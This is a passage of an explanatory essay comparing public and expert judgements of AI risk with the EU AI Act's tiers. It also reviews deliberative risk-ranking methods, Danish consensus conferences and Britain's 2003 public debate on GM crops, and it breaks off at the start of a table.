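Only about one person in four called for a ban on even the least popular systems. These include one that alters a person's face in a political advertisement to influence votes, and another that guesses people's political views from their appearance and behaviour to target advertising at them.

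Support for bans varied slightly more by participants' country than by the system's tier. Americans were about 11 percentage points more likely than Spaniards to choose a ban, while participants were only 9 points more likely to choose one for prohibited systems than for minimal-risk systems. The researchers emphasise how similar the four countries were, and the risk ratings were close. The American participants were twelve years older on average than the Spanish ones, which may explain some of the difference in their support for bans.

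### Why nearly everything looked moderately risky

One explanation Lima and colleagues offer is that people want a minimum standard for all AI, similar to EU data protection law, under which anyone who processes personal data has some duties and riskier processing requires stronger measures. The participants' views on specific requirements support this explanation. They rated how important ten of the Act's requirements were for the last system they saw. Average ratings ranged from 4.05 out of 6 for human oversight to 4.58 for accuracy, robustness and safety, and differed between tiers by about a third of a point at most. The 2020 consultation is also consistent with it, since citizens were less keen than businesses to limit duties to high-risk uses.

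But nobody told the participants how much money or work a requirement would take. Some would probably withdraw their support if a safeguard doubled the price of a book summariser, or if a student had to write technical documentation before sharing a film recommender with friends.

Another explanation is that people can't tell the systems apart. In a pilot with 100 people, most said they understood the legal concepts at least moderately well, but participants often explained the rule of law as simply a set of rules and often mentioned large language models when describing an AI system. Someone who pictures a chatbot whenever they read "AI system" will give similar answers about book summaries and visa applications.

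This explanation is too strong. The gap in ratings between prohibited and minimal-risk systems was small in points, but for liberty it was a medium-sized effect by the usual statistical convention. People who saw more risk to equality in a system were also more likely to want it banned. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that 960 Americans, given concrete scenarios, named a wide range of risks across different contexts. They can therefore distinguish between uses, though they may not rank them as a legislator would.

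The survey's design could explain much of the flatness in the ratings. Its one-line descriptions often left out what makes a practice illegal. For example, one of the "prohibited" systems infers a person's income to target political advertising. The relevant ban covers systems that exploit someone's vulnerability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, but the description mentioned no harm. There was a good reason to leave it out, because mentioning harm pushes people towards a ban. But this meant that participants judged a milder system than the one the Act prohibits. They also had to imagine the missing details. Some may have pictured a careful version of each system and others a careless one, which would pull the average ratings towards the middle.

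Participants also rated the risk to themselves, such as the risk to "your health" or "your access to a fair trial". A 50-year-old German citizen might correctly answer that software for screening visa applications or grading school exams poses little risk to *her*. The Act counts the risk to applicants and pupils, so she could fully agree with its classification and still give a low score.

"Regulated in some way" was the broadest option. It could mean anything from a one-line label to requiring police to get a judge's permission for every use of a system, but Lima and colleagues treat it as equivalent to the Act's high-risk duties. The study also counts a small-talk chatbot as minimal-risk, although the Act requires many chatbots to disclose that they are machines. A participant who chose "in some way" for that chatbot may have wanted what the law already requires.

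The survey is therefore good evidence that few people want AI left unregulated, but much weaker evidence about which duties should apply to which uses. A better test would offer participants several specific duties, state their likely costs, and describe the people exposed to each system.

### Fatigue alarms, chatbots and a rental dispute

Some mismatches between the public and the law are easier to interpret because researchers have found the reasons for them. Kröll, Fleiß and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative population sample for *AI risk perceptions and the effect of AI Act Safeguards*. In a University of Graz summary, Stefan Thalmann, one of the researchers, gives two examples of mismatches in opposite directions.

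Systems that detect fatigue in lorry drivers intervene in driving and may process sensitive biometric data, so EU law imposes strict safeguards. The people surveyed cared more about the benefit to road safety, and Thalmann says they therefore see the legal requirement as excessive. Customer-service chatbots count as low-risk under the Act, but people worried about manipulation, false information and what happens to their data.

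The disagreement over fatigue detection is mostly about acceptability. People can agree that a camera pointed at a driver's face is intrusive and still think it worthwhile if it prevents crashes. The AI workers Hanif and colleagues tested were split over a similar device for similar reasons. But even a system with a large benefit still needs safeguards. A detector that misses one sleeping driver in ten loses much of the benefit people like, and the Act's accuracy and testing requirements exist partly to prevent that.

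Part of the worry about chatbots can be tested, because testers can measure how often a shop's chatbot gives customers false information. Thalmann recommends labelling AI risks more clearly and involving the public in adjusting the categories. Labels could help people who don't know what they are using, but they won't reduce the error rate. He also reports that additional protective measures hardly persuade people who see the technology as particularly risky. If so, moving a system into a stricter tier may make it safer without making those people more willing to use it.

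Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked people for reasons as well as ratings in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*. In June 2025 they gave 488 Germans, with quotas for age, gender and education, a story about a tenant and a landlord who both use generative AI to find out their rights. The two can't agree, so they go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. The researchers classify the mediation as high-risk under the Act, but not the legal advice.

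Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The average was 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for mediation. From these averages alone, the public might seem not to distinguish, as the law does, between advising a party and settling a case.

People rated AI advice and AI mediation nearly the same, but their written answers show that they saw a different balance of risks and benefits in each. Mistakes by the AI were the most common worry about both. The next most common worry about advice was whether the system had the necessary knowledge, for instance of the applicable law. For mediation, it was the lack of a human element, such as empathy. The main benefit people saw in advice was help with procedure, and in mediation it was saving time.

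The story may also have obscured the difference between advice and mediation, which matters in law. Both uses concerned the same modest rental dispute, and participants rated the severity of its risks as only medium. They might have distinguished the two uses more sharply if the court had been deciding custody of a child.

Several participants accepted AI only if lawyers supervised it, and the role of humans was a central theme in their explanations. Yet participants in the four-country survey rated human oversight as the least important of the ten requirements. The studies covered different topics, but it's plausible that people care more about a human judge when they can picture the case than when "human oversight" is one item in a list.

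Lima and colleagues recommend improving the public's knowledge of AI, as does Thalmann. This might help people judge systems more accurately, but it may not bring their judgments closer to the law. Kieslich and colleagues found no significant link between how much people thought they knew about AI and whether they thought its benefits outweighed its risks. People who believed AI gives fair recommendations were more accepting, though all the factors in the analysis together explained only about 11% of the variation.

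### Experts and lay people on the same 71 statements

In *Charting the AI perception gap*, Brauner and colleagues (2026) compared 1,100 residents of Germany with 119 academics who work on AI. They wrote 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. This was a simplified version of the psychologists' studies of dread and other qualities of hazards. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

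The public panel approximated the German population, but the researchers found the experts through their own contacts and recent publications. Most of the experts were from Germany, and 62 of the 119 said they had basic knowledge of AI or were well informed, rather than calling themselves experts or recognised authorities.

On average, lay people rated the risk at 35 and experts rated it at 19. The gap in benefit was larger, at −5 for lay people and 15 for experts. The averages conceal very different patterns, as six uses that are relevant to risk tiers show:

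| In ten years, AI... | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Benefit: experts | Benefit: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervises our behaviour in public | 62 | 46 | −1 | 4 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 56 | 58 | −2 | −30 |
| administers justice | 40 | 65 | 22 | −26 |
| decides who gets an important loan | 29 | 42 | 21 | −13 |
| decides on medical treatments | 13 | 46 | 55 | 6 |
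| drives cars independently | −11 | 36 | 55 | 22 |

These figures are further evidence that lay people can distinguish between uses of AI. The same Germans who gave hiring decisions a risk of 58 gave AI that helps them with tasks a risk of 2. On a seven-point scale, that gap would be about 1.7 points, more than twice the largest gap between tiers in the four-country survey. This comparison is rough because it compares two individual statements with the averages of whole tiers, but it supports the view that the earlier survey's wording or averaging hid distinctions people can make.

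The experts and the public also broadly agree on which uses are riskier than others. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between the two groups' published average risk ratings is about 0.8. The experts' ratings vary more, partly because they saw some uses as nearly harmless, while the public rated most uses on the risky side of neutral. Some of this variation is due to chance, because only about 25 experts rated each statement.

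In some cases, experts saw more risk than the public did. One was AI that supervises people's behaviour in public, which resembles some of the practices the Act bans. Another was AI that "prefers certain groups of people", such as a CV-ranking tool that marks women down. Experts rated its risk at 62, compared with the public's 38, and were far more likely to expect it. They may have seen evidence of a harm that most of its victims can't detect, as officials had with radon.

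Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give less weight to risk than the public does, and their comparison of individuals supports this. Among experts, a person's view of the benefits predicted their overall verdict on AI about three times as strongly as their view of the risks, compared with about twice as strongly among lay people. But when the researchers analysed the average rating of each statement, perceived risk lowered the verdict by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. The public may therefore dislike more uses of AI mainly because it sees more risk and less benefit in them, not because it weighs risk against benefit differently.

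### Other comparisons of experts and the public

In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared how 120 experts and 400 American voters rated 18 AI risks. The voters rated the risks higher, but the relative pattern was similar. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a newer comparison that also covers art, creativity and consciousness, notes that earlier research tended to find practitioners optimistic and the public pessimistic. It cites, for example, a Pew Research Center survey in which American experts who had published on AI were considerably more hopeful than the American public about its effects on medicine, education and the economy.

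People can be optimistic about AI without opposing regulation. In the same survey of 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts were more worried that American regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far, according to Communications of the ACM. The question was about regulation as a whole, so the two groups might still want to regulate different things.

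Some surveys have found experts more worried about AI than the public, the reverse of the usual gap. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* reports what share of each group expected AI's effect on various areas of life to be more negative than positive. Seven areas were among the top eight concerns of both groups. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about five of them, equally pessimistic about relationships, and less pessimistic about jobs.

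The public and the experts also ranked their concerns differently. Employment was the public's second concern, at 55%, and the experts' eighth, at 43%. Wealth inequality was the experts' second concern, at 70%, and the public's seventh, at 37%. A professional with a secure job may well think about the distribution of income while someone else thinks about keeping a job, and neither is necessarily wrong. A regulator who followed the experts might prioritize systems that concentrate wealth, while one who followed the public would start with systems that replace workers.

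The choice of experts can also affect their ranking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 specialists, in which experts give judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. About 79% of those with a recorded region were in North America or Europe, and only two were in Africa. This imbalance matters little for estimating how often a model makes errors on a test, but it matters more for deciding which harms deserve priority, because people in different regions face different harms.

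Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, combines the public's answers with experts' instead of comparing them. He reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet aviation safety standards, and that on expert assessments current AI development is 4,000 times riskier than those standards allow. He likens this level of risk to five large airliners crashing every day. AI does not currently kill nearly that many people, so the estimate must depend heavily on forecasts of future catastrophe, which nobody can check against past accidents.

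The article relies on experts to estimate the risk and on the public to decide how much is acceptable. Both could be right, but the experts' estimate is very uncertain, and the Australians did not have to give anything up to ask for airline-level safety. They might have settled for less if the question had mentioned the benefits they would have to wait for.

### Which disagreements would change a tier

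A disagreement about the overall level of risk changes tiers only if the cutoff between them is a fixed score. Suppose a regulator used Brauner and colleagues' scale and put every use rated above 45 for risk in the high-risk tier. Two of the six uses in the table would be in that tier under the experts' ratings, and four under the public's. If the regulator instead reserved the tier for the two riskiest uses, the public's higher average rating would make no difference.

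Some of the AI Act's rules compare risks, and others set a threshold. The Commission judges additions to Annex III against the uses already on it, so the result would be the same if people rated every use 15 points higher. But a system on the list is exempt only if it poses no significant risk, and people who see more risk everywhere will accept fewer exemptions. The public's higher ratings therefore matter more to how strictly authorities apply the list than to what is on it.

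Disagreement about how to rank the uses affects which ones make the list. If the list had room for only two, both groups would include hiring decisions, but the experts would add the supervision of people in public and the public would add the administration of justice. The two groups' rankings are similar overall, so most such differences would involve uses near the cutoff. The groups rank a few uses, such as medical treatment, so far apart that they would disagree about including them almost wherever the cutoff fell.

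People can agree on every measurement and still put a system in different tiers because they mean different things by "risk". Both groups in the German study rated AI that destroys humanity as less of a personal risk than AI that decides on hiring. Extinction is the worse outcome, so they must have rated it lower because they thought it unlikely, as the experts in particular did. A regulator who followed the severity-first reading of the Act would look at extinction first, however unlikely it seemed. Asking about "your" rights rather than everyone's can also change the order.

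Some apparent disagreements about risk are disagreements about benefits. Experts and the public rated the risk of using AI for hiring decisions almost the same, at 56 and 58, so a tier based on risk alone would be the same for both. But experts rated the benefit as roughly neutral, while the public rated it as clearly poor. People who see little benefit in this use have a reason to ban it, while people who expect it to save time or judge applicants more consistently have a reason to allow it with safeguards.

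## The Carnegie Mellon method for ranking risks by informed deliberation

EPA's 1987 ranking differed from public polls, but the officials who made it had studied the evidence and most of the people polled had not. Nobody could tell how much the two groups would still disagree if they had read the same facts. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University therefore developed a ranking method in which people read information from experts before saying which risks concern them most. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the researchers, had also worked on the studies of dread.

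In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) objected that earlier rankings used widely varying categories and attributes, and that nobody had checked whether the results were reproducible. Their method resembles the mix of analysis and deliberation that the National Research Council's committee proposed in 1996, although lay people join later than the committee wanted.

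### How the method works

The method starts with specialists and ends with individual participants:

1. Specialists choose the hazards and the attributes that describe them, such as deaths per year or how far people can control their exposure.
2. They describe every hazard on a standard sheet that covers the same attributes.
3. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the hazards by overall judgement.
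4. Each participant then says how important each attribute is, and the researchers calculate the order of hazards that these answers imply.
5. The participant compares the two orders and revises the first one if she wants to.
6. A group discusses the hazards and agrees on a ranking.
7. Each participant makes a final ranking alone, which can differ from the group's.

In a version for homeland security, each sheet was four pages long. The first page had a summary and a table of 17 attributes, with low, best and high estimates where there was enough data. The other pages explained how the hazard causes harm, who is exposed to it and what is already being done about it.

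The two ways of ranking are supposed to correct each other. In *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, Morgan, DeKay and Fischbeck describe them as alternative framings that help people reach their best-considered judgement. Suppose a woman puts terrorist bombings first but says the number of deaths per year matters most to her. The calculated order will probably put pandemic flu above bombings. She may realise she had been thinking of a recent attack, or decide that the attributes leave out something she cares about and keep her original order.

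An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. A school district has to rank three hazards, and everyone accepts these estimates for the next ten years:

| Hazard | Deaths | Serious injuries or illnesses | Score with 70% of the weight on deaths | Score with 30% of the weight on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus crashes | 4 | 20 | 71.5 | 33.5 |
| Sports | 2 | 240 | 53 | 57 |
| Food poisoning | 0 | 400 | 30 | 70 |

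To combine the two attributes, an analyst puts each on a scale where the worst of the three hazards scores 100. Bus crashes score 100 for deaths and 5 for injuries, because their 20 injuries are 5% of the worst hazard's 400. One parent puts 70% of the weight on deaths, so her score for bus crashes is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 5 = 71.5, and she ranks them first and food poisoning last. Another parent puts 30% on deaths and gets the reverse order.

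The parents agree on every fact. Their weights imply that the first parent considers one death as bad as about 233 serious injuries or illnesses, while the second considers it as bad as about 43. Once they see those ratios, they can argue about them or realize that the ratios don't reflect what they meant.

### A fictitious school and a fictitious county

In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (2001), Morgan, DeKay and colleagues had 218 risk managers rank health and safety risks to students at a fictional middle school. The full set of materials covered 22 risks. For both individuals and groups, rankings based on overall judgement were reasonably consistent with rankings based on weighted attributes of the risks.

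The managers' rankings were also similar to each other, even though the managers did not always agree about which attributes were most important. If the hazards that kill more people also injure more, almost any weights will give the same order. The two parents' rankings in the earlier example reversed only because the hazard with the most deaths had the fewest injuries. The managers were less consistent, and agreed less, on a set of risks that the researchers call high-variance, so the good results depend partly on which risks people have to rank.

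*Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004) extended the method to environmental harm. In three sessions, 23 lay people ranked 10 hazards in a fictional county in the American Midwest, using 20 attributes. The two ways of ranking were again reasonably consistent. Participants generally gave health and safety more weight than the environment, but the two sets of attributes overlapped in importance, so information about ecosystems seemed to matter to them.

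The researchers measured agreement by averaging the correlations between the rankings of every pair of participants. A value of 1 would mean that everyone ranked the risks in the same order. The table also includes three later workshops on homeland security.

| Participants | Hazards | Agreement at the start | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk managers | Middle school | 0.59 | 0.86 |
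| Lay people | Midwestern county | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Lay people, Pittsburgh | Homeland security | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Lay people, Los Angeles area, first group | Homeland security | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Lay people, Los Angeles area, second group | Homeland security | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Agreement rose every time, though the rise in the first Los Angeles group was small enough to be due to chance. Participants were also satisfied with their group's ranking. On a scale from 0 to 6, the managers' average rating was 4.76 and the homeland security participants' was 4.8. The homeland security participants also tended to approve of a real government department using the rankings, which they rated at 4.5. But people who have just spent most of a day on a task may be inclined to think well of it, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that a ranking is good.

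### Learning or conformity

Agreement can rise because people learn from the sheets or because they give in to the group. In the homeland security workshops, the group's ranking predicted a participant's final ranking better than her own first ranking did, with regression coefficients of 0.66 and 0.36. The coefficients for the managers were similar, at 0.65 and 0.29. Participants said the discussions were open to different views, and that they had learned more from them than they had known beforehand. These answers are reassuring but don't rule out conformity, because people don't always notice when they conform.

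Comparing the groups with each other is a better test. The three homeland security groups met separately, so pressure within one group can't explain why its ranking resembled another's. Correlations between the groups' rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.88, which is fairly good evidence that participants were responding to the information. But all three groups read the same sheets, so a misleading sheet would have misled them all in the same way.

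### The comparison with a national survey

RAND, an American research institute, ran the homeland security workshops. RAND's *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* compares them with a survey on the same ten hazards. The workshops took place in late 2012 and lasted five to six hours each. Their 26 participants had diverse backgrounds but were not a representative sample. The survey took place in May 2013 with 528 respondents, selected and weighted by RAND to represent the country. In the table, 1 is the hazard of greatest concern.

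| Hazard | Average rank in the workshops | Average rank in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic flu | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Hurricane | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Earthquake | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Tornado | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Terrorist bombing | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Toxic industrial accident | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Oil spill | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Anthrax attack | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Cyber-attack | 9.2 | 5.0 |

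The two rankings have a correlation of only about 0.34. Survey respondents were most concerned about bombings, while workshop participants put three natural hazards at the top. The survey averages are also much closer together than the workshop's, and several are near 5.5, roughly what each hazard would have averaged if everyone had ranked them at random. The ratings of AI systems in the four-country survey were similarly close together, so asking people for quick answers may cause some of this clustering.

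*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) concludes from this comparison that the method produces more informed rankings with less evidence of bias. The workshop ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with average deaths per year, compared with 0.35 for the survey ranking. The survey ranking was also only weakly related to most of the other consequences, including injuries and economic damage, so it's hard to explain the difference by saying that respondents cared less about deaths and more about something else. Survey respondents ranked a hazard higher if they had experienced it. For example, people who had experienced hurricanes ranked them almost three places higher than others did.

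The comparison can't show which part of the method made the difference. Survey respondents also received a short summary and a table of data, so the workshops differed from the survey in time, discussion and the attribute exercise. The survey began three weeks after the Boston Marathon bombing, which may explain much of the concern about bombs. The 26 workshop participants had volunteered for a whole day of risk ranking, so they may have been unusually willing to read tables of data.

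However, information and discussion seemed to change rankings little in a study of 28 hazards, which ranged from bacteria in food to banned substances in tattoo ink. Researchers gave one group of lay people detailed information about each hazard and had them discuss it, and gave another group no information. The two groups' rankings were highly correlated, as were the rankings before and after discussion. People may already have had settled views about food, whereas few have thought about how an anthrax attack compares with an oil spill. If so, deliberation will change a ranking most where the hazards are unfamiliar.

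### Whether lay people and risk managers rank alike

The agreement figures for managers and lay people measure agreement within each group, and the two groups in the table ranked different hazards. Although the figures look similar, they therefore can't show that managers and lay people would rank hazards in the same order after reading the same sheets.

The results of the tests on other subjects conflict. In the study of 28 hazards, lay people and experts gave significantly different rankings to 18 of them. The lay people were more concerned about pesticides and genetically modified food, and the experts about bacteria and allergens. Trust was an important predictor of the lay people's rankings, which suggests that information may not be enough if people don't believe those who wrote the sheet.

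But in a survey of 2,065 people about 12 environmental risks, participants came close to the experts' ranking when they considered all the risks together, whereas their answers differed when they assessed the risks one at a time. Participants in the four-country survey on AI also rated systems one at a time, and each saw only four of the 48. So some of the apparent disagreement between the public and the AI Act might disappear if people could compare the uses side by side.

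On this evidence, shared information sometimes brings lay people closer to experts, but not always. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three reasons why people rank risks differently: they define the hazards differently, they are wrong or uninformed about the effects, or they disagree about how serious those effects are. The sheets are meant to remove the first two reasons, so any remaining difference may reflect the third rather than a failure of the method.

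### Who chooses the hazards and writes the sheets

Specialists make the early choices, which can affect the result as much as the participants' weights do. Suppose the school district in the example adds seasonal flu to its list, with no deaths and 4,000 serious illnesses. Flu is now the worst hazard for illness, so food poisoning drops from 100 to 10 on that scale, sports from 60 to 6 and bus crashes from 5 to 0.5. If the second parent keeps 30% of the weight on deaths, bus crashes score about 30, sports 19 and food poisoning 7. Her ranking of these three has reversed, although nothing about them has changed. A careful facilitator would ask her to reconsider her weights, but she might not realise that she needs to.

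The researchers tried to base the attributes on what lay people care about. Morgan, DeKay and Fischbeck's *2000 Progress Report* describes experiments, run before the researchers wrote the new sheets, in which lay respondents used candidate attributes for environmental risks. It also calls writing the sheets very labour-intensive. This limits the method in practice, because specialists would have to research and review a new sheet for every hazard and keep it up to date.

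When a government department is in charge, the list of risks can be limited to its own responsibilities, as it was in the homeland security assessment of 2018. RAND's report for the department covers only the steps in which specialists choose and describe the hazards. The final list had 28 threats and hazards. It did not include climate change, which alters hazards such as flooding and so did not count as a hazard itself, although EPA's officials had ranked it in the top group for ecosystems in 1987. The specialists also left out risks that arise from the way the homeland security agencies are organised, funded and overseen.

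Willis and Tighe's team acknowledge that writing the sheets involves "considerable subjective input". The people writing each sheet had to turn the literature into order-of-magnitude estimates and decide whether, for example, environmental damage was low, medium or high. Some gaps in the data remained. Experts inside the department and at RAND reviewed the sheets, but the volume containing them is for official use only, so the public can't check the judgements in it or use it to rank the hazards.

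### From an order to a tier

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show where a tier should begin. If a group ranks ten uses of AI, the top use may be slightly riskier than the second or a hundred times riskier, and the order is the same.

The Department of Homeland Security had this problem when it compared threats that cross the border, such as terrorism, drugs and invasive species. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, published in 2016, describes how the department added a step after the ranking to convert the order into a ratio scale, on which a score of 40 means twice as much risk as a score of 20. The department could then identify the threats that stood out from the rest.

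This works well if there is a large gap in the scores. If three threats score 100, 90 and 85 and the next scores 20, few people would object to drawing the line below the third. If the scores are evenly spaced, such as 100, 90, 80 and 70, there is no obvious place to draw it. The scale is also relative. One threat will always be at the top, even if all of them are trivial, so somebody still has to judge how much risk is too much.

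That judgement also depends on benefits, and none of the 17 attributes on the homeland security sheets is a benefit. Leaving benefits out makes sense for earthquakes and anthrax attacks, but people use AI because they expect to gain from it. A ranking by risk alone would have missed the disagreement between German experts and the public over AI in hiring, which was about its benefit. Researchers could add benefits to the sheets, but participants would then be ranking uses by how acceptable they are rather than how risky, and the results of the earlier tests might not apply.

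### Hazards without good statistics

Most of the hazards in these tests have a history that specialists can summarise. The main exception was a terrorist nuclear detonation, which has never happened, and its sheet had the widest range of estimates. The three workshop groups ranked it first, third and sixth. Some participants pointed out that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon. Others argued that weapons have kept advancing throughout history and that such an attack is inevitable in the long run. The sheet could not settle this, so participants disagreed about facts as well as values, although the method is supposed to prevent factual disagreement.

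Nobody appears to have used the method, or a close variant, to rank uses of AI with the public. It would probably work best for uses that leave records. A sheet on CV-ranking software could report how many qualified women the software rejects and how often recruiters overrule it, though someone would first have to decide which borderline candidates count as qualified. A sheet on AI that helps someone build a bioweapon would be more like the one on nuclear terrorism. It could give a best estimate, but participants would have good reason to doubt it, and their ranking would depend heavily on whether they believed it.

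## Consensus conferences and Britain's public debate on genetically modified crops

In the Carnegie Mellon method, specialists choose the hazards and write the information sheets before lay people take part. In 1987, the Danish Board of Technology instead let a panel of lay people decide what to ask about gene technology and helped them pick the experts who would answer. In 2003, the British government ran a larger, less structured exercise on genetically modified (GM) crops, with a science review, an economic review and a national debate in parallel. It then had to decide how to use the results of all three.

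### From expert advice to lay panels

Technology assessment began as expert advice to legislators. The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that members could judge new technologies without relying on the agencies and companies that promoted them. The office's staff wrote reports with help from outside specialists and from advisory panels that included interest groups, usually setting out several policy options for Congress to choose from. Elected politicians therefore decided what was acceptable, and citizens without an organisation to represent them had no regular role. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995.

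Denmark set up its Board of Technology in 1986, after public controversy over biotechnology and computing. The consensus conference came to Europe from American medicine, according to the Open University. In the American version, a panel made up mostly of doctors and researchers heard evidence about a treatment and wrote an agreed statement. The Danes used a panel of lay people instead.

Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, connect this choice to a Danish tradition that they trace to the nineteenth-century priest and politician N.F.S. Grundtvig. In this tradition, experts owe allegiance to their field, while ordinary people can judge for the community as a whole. This claim about impartiality is only partly convincing. Lay people have no research grants to protect, but a farmer or a parent may still have a stake in how a country regulates food.

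### How a consensus conference works

In the Board's own description, reproduced in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, the organisers first invite, for example, 1,000 randomly chosen adults. From those who want to take part, they pick 14 who differ as much as possible in age, sex, education, occupation and home region. They exclude anyone who works professionally on the topic, according to the Context Institute.

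Over two weekends, the panel reads background material, writes the questions for the conference and helps choose the experts. A panel on GM food could ask who will own the seeds as well as whether the food is safe, and the organisers would then have to find someone who knows about seed ownership.

The conference itself lasts three days and is open to the public. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts address the panel's questions, which may concern law, economics and ethics as well as biology. The next morning, panel members ask individual experts to clarify or expand on their answers, and the audience can ask questions too. The panel then withdraws to write its verdict. It discusses a first draft late in the evening and tries to find wording that every member accepts. On the last day it presents the document to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts may correct factual errors but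 have no say over the panel's opinions. The Board then sends the verdict to members of parliament, together with the experts' papers.

This procedure is close to what the American committee of 1996 had in mind, because the panel's concerns determine which evidence it hears. The rule for the last day is more questionable because it assumes that everyone can tell a factual error from an opinion. If a panel writes that too little is known about long-term effects, a toxicologist may want to correct it, but deciding how much knowledge is enough is partly a value judgement.

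Fourteen volunteers also can't show how many Danes share their view. Another fourteen might reach a different verdict, and the search for unanimous wording can hide disagreement. But the method is fairly quick. The Context Institute puts the whole process at about six months, compared with about two years for a report by the American office.

### What the conferences changed in Denmark

The Board says its conferences led to political debate and sometimes to new regulation, such as a ban on using gene tests in hiring and insurance. After the first conference, in 1987, parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. In both cases politicians acted in line with a panel's concerns, but they may already have been inclined to do so.

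Although foreign observers praised the Danish model, Horst and Irwin found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone directly into public policy. For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed Danish members of parliament and commissioned a public poll. He concluded that participation supports ordinary policy-making but doesn't replace it. Such influence is hard to detect, because a politician who has read a panel's report may vote differently without citing it.

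The Board depended heavily on politicians' goodwill. In 2002 a new prime minister attacked the "tyranny of experts" and published a list of advisory bodies to close, which included the Board even though it had spent fifteen years giving lay people a voice. It survived with less money. According to EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, Parliament repealed the Board's founding law in 2012, and it continued as a private foundation, which has been called Democracy X since 2024. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* explains that members of parliament generally appreciated the Board's work, but that a sharper divide between left and right had reduced their demand for independent assessments. The American office relied on experts and also lost its legislature's support, so lay participation probably wasn't the reason the Danish Board was vulnerable.

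### Britain's three strands

Britain held its first national consensus conference in November 1994. The Open University's *Consensus conferences* describes a panel of 16, including a road sweeper and an airline pilot, who discussed how to regulate plant biotechnology. The subject became much more divisive over the next few years. The BSE ("mad cow") crisis damaged trust in official reassurances about food, shops withdrew a GM tomato paste, and campaigners attacked the fields where the government was testing GM crops. In 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body with members from different sides of the argument, recommended a public debate. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, agreed in 2002 and set up two reviews to run alongside it.

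The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, led the science review. His panel of 24 considered 600 papers on 17 topics, many of which the public had raised, according to BioWorld. The Foundation for Science and Technology's list of members (2003) includes employees of the biotechnology companies Monsanto and Syngenta, an adviser from the conservation agency English Nature, social scientists and a clergyman. Like the American committee of 1983, the panel sought impartiality by balancing its members' competing interests.

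The panel found no verified harm from the GM products that people and animals had eaten for seven years. It thought existing GM crops very unlikely to invade the countryside or poison wildlife, and identified their effect on farmland wildlife as the main environmental question. It concluded that science did not justify banning or approving all GM crops, and that regulators should judge them case by case. One member, Carlo Leifert of a centre for organic agriculture, had resigned a month before the report came out. He told Times Higher Education that the review was moving towards saying there was nothing to worry about, and that it was ignoring too many issues.

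The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit carried out the economic review, a study of costs and benefits. Beckett summarised it for parliament, saying that the GM crops then available offered British farmers only small and limited benefits, but that later ones could be worth considerably more (Hansard, 2004).

The public debate, called "GM Nation?", was the most unusual strand. An independent board ran it, with members from across the range of opinion on GM. In November 2002 the organisers held nine discussion workshops, eight of them with people who had not been active on the issue, and used what they heard to write the questions and background material. The debate itself took place from 3 June to 18 July 2003. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes three kinds of open meeting: six large national events with about 1,000 participants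 in total, about 40 hosted by councils and other large organisations, and an estimated 600 or more arranged by local groups.

Rowe and colleagues give the organisers' estimate that 20,000 people attended the open meetings. A news story in GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (2003), a page on an anti-GM campaign site, puts attendance at at least 8,000. The number of completed questionnaires, about 36,500, is more important because the organisers could count the answers.

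### What the people who took part thought

GMWatch also reproduced the organisers' analysis of the questionnaires in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). Of the respondents, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in the UK, 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. Only 8% were happy to eat GM food.

The organisers looked for signs of a coordinated campaign. In a random sample of 200 written comments, they found three with an identical list of questions and no other evidence of organised replies. They also noted that 69% of respondents had never been to a meeting about GM before the debate. But the sample could be biased even without a campaign, because people who feel strongly about GM food are more likely to fill in a form about it and to pass a form on to friends who agree with them.

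Rowe and colleagues, the official evaluators of the debate, commissioned a survey to measure this bias. Just after the debate ended, the polling company MORI put the same attitude questions to 1,363 people, chosen and weighted to match the British population. Of these, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*. The table compares the two sets of answers, with the wording shortened. On the environment and consumers, the published summary of the survey is less specific than the questionnaire.

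| Share who agreed | Debate questionnaires | Representative survey |
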